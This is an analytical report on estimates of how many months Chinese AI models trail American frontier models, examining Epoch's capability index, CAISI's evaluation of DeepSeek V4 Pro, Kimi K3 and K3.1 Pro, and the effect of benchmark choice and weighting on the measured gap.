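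Six months is the better estimate of how far behind these models were. The 5% rule counts a model as level with another if there is at least a 5% chance that it scores as high, which favors the follower, especially when the data are poor. For example, Qwen3-Max scores 143.8 in Epoch's later data, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. There is at least a 5% chance that its score is above 150, where GPT-5's is fixed, so the rule would count it as level with GPT-5, which came out only seven weeks earlier. Yet its best estimate is below that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already six months old when Qwen3-Max came out. Qwen3-Max is a closed model and was not part of the open-weight comparison, but the rule could favor any model with few test results in the same way.

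The October 2025 analysis has the same mismatch. It reported an average gap of 7 points and 3.5 months, but gaining 7 points takes 5.6 months at 15 points a year, and longer at the slower speed of 2023. The mismatch affects the seven-month Chinese average less, because its 1-point allowance equals less than a month of progress at the recent speed.

### What can move the estimate

Frontier models have begun to improve faster. In Epoch's best fit to the record scores, the yearly gain rises from about 8 points to about 15 in April 2024, though the change could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. It roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. A seven-month gap equaled about 5 points at the old rate and equals about 9 at the new one, so an average in months over the whole period combines gaps of quite different sizes in points.

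The lag peaked at 14 months when the gap in scores was small, because American models barely improved on GPT-4 for a year after its release. DeepSeek took those 14 months to match GPT-4, releasing DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 with a score of 125.5, against 125.8 for the original GPT-4. The best American model by then, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.3, less than 2 points ahead of DeepSeek-V2. At the end of 2025 the lag in months was shorter, but the best Chinese model was almost 9 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. The early scores are rough (GPT-4's interval runs from about 115 to 133), but it is fairly clear that the capability gap had grown even though the lag in months had shrunk.

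Individual releases also change the gap abruptly. On November 17, 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the best American model, GPT-5 Pro, by 4.2 points, or 3.6 months at 14 points a year. The next day, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which widened the gap to 7 points, or six months. Averaging over many days smooths out such jumps.

A model enters the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, and Chinese models sometimes lack enough results. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 had no ECI when Epoch calculated the seven-month average, and MiniMax-M2, from another Chinese lab, was also missing in October 2025. Each day's comparison uses the best Chinese model with a score, so a missing Chinese model can only make the gap look larger. The effect may be small. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had no score in the May 2026 analysis, but it later scored 149.2, below the 151.0 of Kimi K2.6, which was already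 in the data.

Two other problems make the gap look smaller than it is. The models that American labs hold back have no public scores. Epoch also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. This is probably because developers of open-weight models tune them more to the public tests. Epoch doesn't estimate how much, in months, either problem shrinks the measured gap. Developers might also publish only their best results, which Epoch partly guards against by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

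Scores also shift when Epoch adds new results, because it recalculates every model's score at once. Kimi K2 Thinking was 1.7 points below o3 in the data behind the seven-month average, but 0.95 points below in the data from September 2026. The newer gap is just inside the 1-point allowance, which reverses one of the original findings. By Epoch's rule, a Chinese model did match o3 before the end of 2025, less than seven months after o3's release.

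The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they assumed it for simplicity. Their formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A model's place on the index therefore depends partly on which abilities the benchmarks cover. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can have a mathematics score of 160 with a general score of 155. At 14 points a year, that five-point difference equals over four months of progress.

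There is still good reason to think the single number measures something real. It explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), which Ho and colleagues had not used to build it, while the median individual benchmark explained 62%. But time horizons are also benchmark results, so this doesn't show that the index predicts how useful a model is outside tests.

### Scores since May 2026

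Epoch AI updated its trend with data from September 1, 2026. It found that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The update doesn't include a new average for either gap, but its list of scores is enough for a rough calculation.

On May 19, 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.6. That is slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier, and 8.2 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader at the time. At 14 points a year, 8.2 points is seven months, so the two ways of measuring the lag roughly agree with each other and with the average for 2023 to 2025. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 and narrowed the gap to about 5 points.

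All of these gaps are backward-looking. The forward-looking gap is harder to estimate because the measured speed of Chinese progress on the index depends heavily on the starting model. The best Chinese score rose by 14.7 points a year from V3, released in December 2024, to Qwen3.7-Max, but by only 10.4 points a year from R1, released less than four weeks after V3. Chinese labs would have needed 6.7 months from May 2026 to reach GPT-5.5 Pro's score at the first speed, and 9.4 months at the second.

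## The US government's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4

On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores just below GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached much the same result with different tests, which it ran in April 2026, the month DeepSeek released the model. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on May 1, 2026, put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate was shorter, and the scores it published suggest an even shorter lag.

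| Lag of V4 Pro | Who estimated it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 months | CAISI, from DeepSeek's published scores | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose |
| 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek | Standard reasoning benchmarks |
| About 8 months | CAISI, from its own tests | Benchmarks that CAISI chose |

### DeepSeek's account of its model

V4 Pro is an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and it uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek kept V3's mixture-of-experts design and mainly changed the attention mechanism, so that the model can handle a million tokens of text at once. Some layers merge the stored keys and values of neighboring tokens and attend only to the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to every entry. At a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much attention memory as V3.2, an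 earlier DeepSeek model.

After V4's main training on 33 trillion tokens, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, using the reinforcement learning method it had used for R1. It then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. This is distillation, but with DeepSeek's own models as the teachers.

DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It infers a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" from these results. The comparison would support a slightly shorter lag, because V4 had already passed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were only four to five months older.

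That estimate covers only reasoning. For programming, DeepSeek built a private test of 30 tasks from its engineers' real work. V4 Pro solved 67% and Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old, solved 70%, a difference of one task. On 30 Chinese office tasks, human judges who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated V4 Pro at least as good as the newer Opus 4.6 in 63% of comparisons. So by DeepSeek's own tests, the lag was about five months in programming and none in office work.

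The two-month figure comes from DeepSeek's main table of results, from which CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The American models do slightly better even in this table. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 benchmarks that have scores for both, and had the best score of all six models on only 3 of 22.

### How CAISI got eight months

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of them are held out, meaning that the questions are not public, so a developer can't train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. One is PortBench, which CAISI built. It gives a model a working program and asks for the same program in another programming language, then runs hidden tests on the result. The other is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation that a few outside organizations may have seen. The scores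 are in percent, except in the last row:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
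| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of Epoch's formula, called the one-parameter model. It works with individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope, so every question counts as equally good at telling stronger AI models from weaker ones. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. In a report for NIST, the government standards institute that includes CAISI, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that explicit statistical models make benchmarking more accurate.

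CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. It fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then drew one straight trend line through the models that had set the American record and another through those that had set the Chinese record. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

On the scale of the overall scores, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are higher by a factor of

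3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

The tripling is rounded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) uses a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, which would make the difference about 14-fold. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about three times as high.

A factor of 12.5 in the odds of success produces different gaps in percentage points depending on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 58% chance, a gap of 48 points. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance, and the gap is only 9 points.

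A benchmark contains both kinds of task, so the two models' odds differ less when calculated from their average scores. Suppose V4 Pro would solve half of a benchmark's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. It would average 50% and GPT-5.5 would average 79%, which is less than a fourfold difference in odds. Their PortBench scores, 44% and 78%, are similar to these averages.

CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, American models gained about 460 points in the eight months up to GPT-5.5. At that rate, 28 points is only about two weeks of progress. The choice of benchmarks can shift the result by much more than that.

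### Which benchmarks make the difference

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA Diamond. It trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek reported no results for these last three benchmarks.

CAISI's weighting increases the effect of the cybersecurity, abstract reasoning and PortBench results. Across the nine benchmarks used to test V4 Pro, the first two count for a fifth each and PortBench for a tenth, so together they determine half of the overall score, compared with a third if all nine counted equally. There is a good case for CAISI's choice, since the three mathematics tests measure nearly the same skill and all four models scored at least 90% on them. But any choice of weights affects the estimate, and one that favored mathematics would have produced a shorter lag.

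DeepSeek and CAISI both tested V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Both found that it scored 90% on GPQA Diamond. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% for V4 Pro and 79% for Opus 4.6. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, token budgets and the software that lets a model act as an agent. V4 Pro's score dropped more than Opus 4.6's under CAISI's setup, so part of its lag may reflect a poor fit with CAISI's tools. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result to rule out setup errors, but GPQA is a multiple-choice test and can't reveal a problem with agent software.

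Two details in CAISI's data count against memorization of public tests as the main reason for V4 Pro's poor results on held-out ones. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public according to CAISI's July report. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same profile, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. V4 Pro may be weaker at long, unfamiliar tasks, which older public tests no longer measure well.

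### CAISI's other reports on Chinese models

CAISI first reported on DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version of R1, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which covered security and censorship as well as performance. According to NIST, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every performance benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1.

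In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released that month. CAISI's *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. That description fits the models' equal scores of 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, better than it fits the results on CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity test, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher.

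These reports include scores for GPT-5, the model that CAISI later matched with V4 Pro. Four benchmarks appear in both sets of results (in percent):

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63 | 55 | 56 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87 | 79 | 84 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92 | 78 | 84 | 97 |
| SMT 2025 | 92 | 86 | 93 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat GPT-5 on all four of these benchmarks. If CAISI's test settings were similar in both rounds, V4 Pro must have done worse than GPT-5 on some of the other benchmarks for their overall results to be similar. The eight months would then be an average of a shorter lag in mathematics, science and software repair and a longer one in areas such as cybersecurity or abstract puzzles.

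The July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026, also suggests that the estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Yet GLM-5.2 scored within two points of V4 Pro on all seven software, science and mathematics tests, and was clearly ahead only on CTF-Archive, with 39% to 32%. By July, CAISI no longer listed ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, among its benchmarks. That change may partly explain why CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 but GLM-5.2, with such similar scores, to a model four months newer.

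### Objections and answers

CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. When the September 2025 report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda.

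CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance. It also ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. Committing in advance kept CAISI from dropping a test because V4 Pro did well on it, but CAISI could still have chosen domains where Chinese models were known to be weak. It had known since September that the gap was largest in software and cybersecurity, though both are reasonable things for a government to test.

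Outsiders can't check PortBench because it is kept secret to prevent contamination. CAISI has promised a detailed description, but independent measurements are a better check. Epoch, which has no government role, got nearly the same result. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 70 tests of narrow cybersecurity skills and placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. That means a lag of roughly five to eight months. The British institute works closely with CAISI (they later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together), so its result is less independent than Epoch's.

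CAISI's findings have some support in China too. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, as CAISI also found. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the lag since DeepSeek's breakthrough at only two to three months, but doesn't explain how he arrived at that estimate.

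The Decoder also objected that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant one. CAISI wrote only that the American lead tends to be about eight months, not that it is growing. But its trend lines can't show a constant lead in months if one is steeper than the other, so they are a poor guide to how the gap is changing.

The cost comparison can also be criticized for leaving out expensive American models, against which V4 Pro would probably have looked much cheaper. CAISI wanted a model of similar capability and price, so it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, and compared V4 Pro only with GPT-5.4 mini. The two models' overall scores, 749 and 800, are close. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. These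 figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failed attempts. CAISI was at least willing to publish this result in DeepSeek's favor, after finding in September 2025 that a comparable American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

### Why percentage gaps look smaller

Several widely quoted figures make the gap look almost negligible. China Daily reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, just before V4 came out. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. By October its figure was about 3%.

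The October figure comes from LiveBench, a leaderboard that scores models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a newer model than V4 Pro, and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of the Anthropic model's score.

A percentage like this has no fixed relation to time, because the leader may be improving very slowly on the test in question. On GPQA Diamond, for example, CAISI measured 86.9% for GPT-5 and 91% for Opus 4.6, which came out six months later. American models therefore gained about 0.7 points a month:

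- A gap of 2.7% below Opus 4.6 is 2.5 points, or about three and a half months.
- A gap of 6% is 5.5 points, or about eight months.

These conversions are rough, since CAISI's margin of error on GPQA Diamond is about two points, but they show that a small difference in scores can represent most of a year of progress. Scores rise more slowly as they approach 100%, because only the hardest questions are left, and mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

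The same caution applies to LiveBench, where a 2.3-point gap equals almost five months if the leader gains half a point a month, but about five weeks if it gains two. The gap's fall from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in October suggests that Chinese models gained ground after V4. This is better evidence than either number alone because it compares scores on one leaderboard. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the figures, considers V4.1 Flash comparable to the leading American systems but warns that such rankings change. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026).

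Percentages are even less meaningful for preference ratings, which come from a judge comparing two models' answers and picking the better one. DeepSeek's own table includes one for office work, GDPval-AA, where V4 Pro scores 1554 and GPT-5.4 scores 1674. V4 Pro's rating is 7% lower, but on the usual scale a 120-point deficit means losing about two out of three comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 4.5% without changing those odds. CAISI's overall scores also have an arbitrary zero. V4 Pro's 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260, but the two models' averages on the three mathematics tests are 2% apart.

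## Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, eleven weeks after CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said America's "commanding lead in advanced AI" was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which quoted him, put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline.

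The evidence came mostly from two rankings. K3 placed third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were released 37 and 7 days earlier. It placed first for web coding on Arena, a site where visitors vote on which of two models did better. Even Axios claimed only that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that the rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos model, which the public couldn't use.

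Axios also reported that K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, but the saving depends on the work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the firm's private test of long office tasks, K3 came second to Fable 5, but it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

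### The model and the tests Moonshot chose

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Like DeepSeek's V3 and V4, it is a mixture of experts, and it runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token. The model card, as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, gives 104 billion active parameters per token, about twice as many as V4 Pro. Of its 93 layers, 69 condense the earlier text into a summary of fixed size instead of storing something for every token, so long documents take less computation to process. The other 24 use information from individual tokens, stored in compressed form as in V3.

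Larger models usually score higher, so K3's results could come from using more computing power on each answer rather than from a new idea. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought that the model's practical performance might be about what one would expect from a Kimi model of this size, and that it would be a while before Moonshot could make such a jump again.

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 sorted the benchmarks by subject:

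| Subject | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Vision | 12 |
| Work as an agent | 12 |
| Coding | 8 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 |

Vision and agent tests make up 24 of the 35 tests Moonshot reported. Moonshot left out the hardest mathematics tests and reported nothing on long documents, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or how many tokens the model needs to reach an answer. scaling01 concluded that K3 was comparable to the leading American models in coding, but that the tests were not enough to establish that it was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They were also not enough to establish that K3 had passed Fable 5, which did better on most of the tests Moonshot itself had picked.

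Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, noticed some brittleness in K3 and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. In an early result from Epoch AI, K3 did worse on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. This is consistent with Clark's suspicion, but K3 may just be weak at mathematics.

### One model, several gaps

scaling01 measured K3's lag on two indexes and in several ways (in months):

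| Index | From the next stronger American model | From the next weaker one | Interpolated | Between trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 (Fable 5) | 1.6 (Opus 4.8) | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| ECI, provisional score | 4.4 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 5.3 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The first two columns come from release dates alone. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. The lag was more than 37 days (1.2 months) because K3 scored below Fable 5, and less than 49 days (1.6 months) because it scored above Opus 4.8.

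Interpolation picks a point between the two dates according to the scores. The result of 1.48 months implies that K3 stood about a third of the way from Opus 4.8 up to Fable 5:

1.61 − ⅓ × (1.61 − 1.22) = 1.48

K3 scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5.3-Codex on the ECI, so the interpolated lag is nearly the full 5.3 months back to that model's release in February.

The last column is the distance between the curves that scaling01 fitted to the two countries' record-setting models. The curves for the Artificial Analysis index are S-shaped because scores can't exceed 100. On that index, the curves give a lag of 2.9 months, almost twice the interpolated lag of 1.5 months, because K3 scored well above the trend of earlier Chinese models. Which estimate was better depended on whether Moonshot could keep up the new pace, which nobody could know in July.

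The answer depends more on the choice of index than on the choice of method. K3 does well on tests of agents and short coding tasks, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 considers that index a good guide to everyday usefulness but thinks the ECI is a better guide to general capability, partly because nobody chooses the ECI's weights by hand.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) can use only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, so it excludes ratings from head-to-head votes, such as Arena's web-coding ranking, where K3 came first. A company that wanted web pages built would have found K3 much less than five months behind, while a mathematician would have found it further behind than that.

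### Looking forward to Mythos Preview

The third set of estimates concerns how long a Chinese lab would need to match Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model on April 7, 2026, and gave access to selected organizations only. It has no official ECI score, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index and arrived at 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. The analyst then extended three trend lines to see when each would reach 161:

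| Trend line | Reaches 161 on | 90% interval | Months after April 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | December 23, 2026 | November 7 to February 22 | 8.6 |
| Z.ai | December 31, 2026 | October 24 to April 21 | 8.8 |
| All Chinese record-setters | March 7, 2027 | December 28 to June 18 | 11.0 |

The last column shows how many months after Mythos Preview's announcement a Chinese lab was forecast to catch up with it. More than three of those months had already passed when K3 came out. From July 16, China was forecast to need another 5.3 months on Moonshot's trend or 7.7 months on the national one.

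The intervals also treat Mythos Preview's score as exactly 161, but uncertainty about that score matters at least as much as uncertainty about Moonshot's trend. At Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year, its trend line would reach the target 2.6 months earlier, in early October 2026, if the true score was 158, and 4.3 months later, in early May 2027, if it was 166.

### Epoch's score for K3

scaling01 had to estimate K3's ECI score because Epoch had not yet published one, and made two attempts. The first converted K3's Artificial Analysis score. A straight line fits the relation between the two indexes badly, because one is capped at 100 and the other has no ceiling. The analyst removed the cap by replacing each score *p*, written as a fraction, with its log-odds:

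logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

On the new scale, the step from 90 to 97 is about 4.5 times as large as the step from 50 to 57. Switching to this scale reduced the average error of the conversion by 37% and gave K3 a score of 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0.

When Epoch's first test results arrived, scaling01 combined them with some of Moonshot's own figures and directly computed an index of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The gaps in the table above use this number.

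Epoch's later score for K3 is 157.3, which is inside both intervals. The discarded conversion was closer, missing by 1.0 points against 1.8 for the direct calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, so 1.8 points is about a month and a half of progress. K3 may therefore have been closer to the frontier than the provisional score indicated, but some of the rise could be due to a shift in Epoch's whole scale.

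Comparing K3 with American models on Epoch's later scale avoids that problem. K3 was about 5 points behind the leader, or 4.3 months at a rate of 14 points a year. This supports the estimate of four to five months, while the 6.1 months between the trend lines seems too long for K3 itself.

### Cybersecurity tests

Moonshot had reported no cybersecurity results, but two governments ran their own cybersecurity tests. In July, Clark reports, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed on its narrow cyber tests like closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older.

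The institute also tests models on simulated networks, where they must carry out a long attack from start to finish. In these tests, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was released. CAISI's results for V4 Pro had shown a similar pattern.

K3 arrived too late for that comparison. The British institute and CAISI tested it jointly within a week of its release and published the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a set of 41 tasks that involve turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the leading American models achieved it on about half the tasks. The simulated network has 32 steps and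 would take a human expert about 20 hours:

| Model | Average step reached | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what the public could get them to do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

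UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months, and they called them preliminary because they could run only a few of their tests on K3. Still, K3 was far behind in a field its developer had left off the list, though it had nearly caught up on the Artificial Analysis index in July.

### What unreleased models change

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using in some version since February 24, affects the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps in different ways.

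It was so much better than K3 that it doesn't affect K3's backward-looking gap, which scaling01 puts at 4.4 to 5.3 months with or without it. A hidden model would lengthen that gap only if it had reached K3's level before GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February.

The forward-looking gap depends directly on the best model in existence. In July, someone who knew only about public models would have taken Fable 5, released on June 9, as the target. Its ECI score was 160, one point below the estimate for Mythos Preview, so including Mythos Preview barely changes the target. But it makes the date when an American lab first had that capability 63 days earlier, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, or 105 days earlier, counting from its first internal use.

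Hidden models also distort trends. In scaling01's analysis, Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it. The higher rate suggests that Chinese labs are falling behind quickly, while the lower one suggests a much steadier gap. Outsiders could include Mythos Preview only because Anthropic published a score for it. If a lab says nothing about an internal model, its public trend is too low and outsiders can't correct it.

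Chinese labs also have finished models that they haven't released, and these are even harder to date. Moonshot, for example, must have had an internal version of K3 before July 16.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the new index

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. It is the same size as K3 but has had further training. It scored 55 on that week's Artificial Analysis index, compared with 44 for K3, and ranked fourth in the world (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). K3 had scored 57 in July, but Artificial Analysis had since made the index harder, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. K3.1 Pro also improved on K3 in a test of command-line work, from 13% to 67%, and in one cybersecurity test, from 58% to 95%.

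Moonshot made the next jump in three months without a larger model, so thezvi was wrong to expect a long wait. The gains were uneven, though. K3.1 Pro raised the score on physics problems only from 23% to 25%, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, from 47% to 52%.

Four days after the release, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version in which 60% of the weight comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers. K3.1 Pro had trailed the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by 3 points. In the new version it trailed by 12, scoring 46 to Opus 5.5's 58. Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to ninth.

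One explanation is that Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro on public test questions or close imitations of them. The coding results fit this. K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on the command-line test. But on FrontierCode, a set of coding tasks that its makers keep secret, Opus 5.5 scored 46% and the best open-weight model, which wasn't K3.1 Pro, scored 28%.

Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had talked to many Chinese labs and found that they had not made mathematics and science a priority. Science makes up a quarter of the new index. Moonshot's own figures support Hsu. On an agent test of scientific research tasks, Moonshot reported 38% for K3.1 Pro, 63% for Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot has no reason to understate its own model's score, so this weakness is real and doesn't depend on who wrote the questions. An office-work test on which K3.1 Pro had come third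 was also dropped from the new index.

Both explanations are probably partly right. To the extent that Moonshot tuned the model to public tests, the 3-point gap made it look closer to the American models than it was. To the extent that Moonshot neglected science, the 3-point gap was a fair measure of coding and office work, and the lab could narrow the 12-point gap by changing its priorities.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue more broadly against relying on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to an era and misjudges models from other eras. They also say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. Judged by the ability to do such work, Chinese models came much closer to American ones between January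 2025 and August 2026, even if the lag in months did not shrink.

### Where the 93 days come from

*Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched an American model "within 93 days". The number comes from a post that the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka published the day before, but it measures something else there.

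Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched alongside its new Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index applies item response theory to the firm's own tests, so its method is similar to the ECI's but the tests are different. K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index. The first closed model to score at least 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1.

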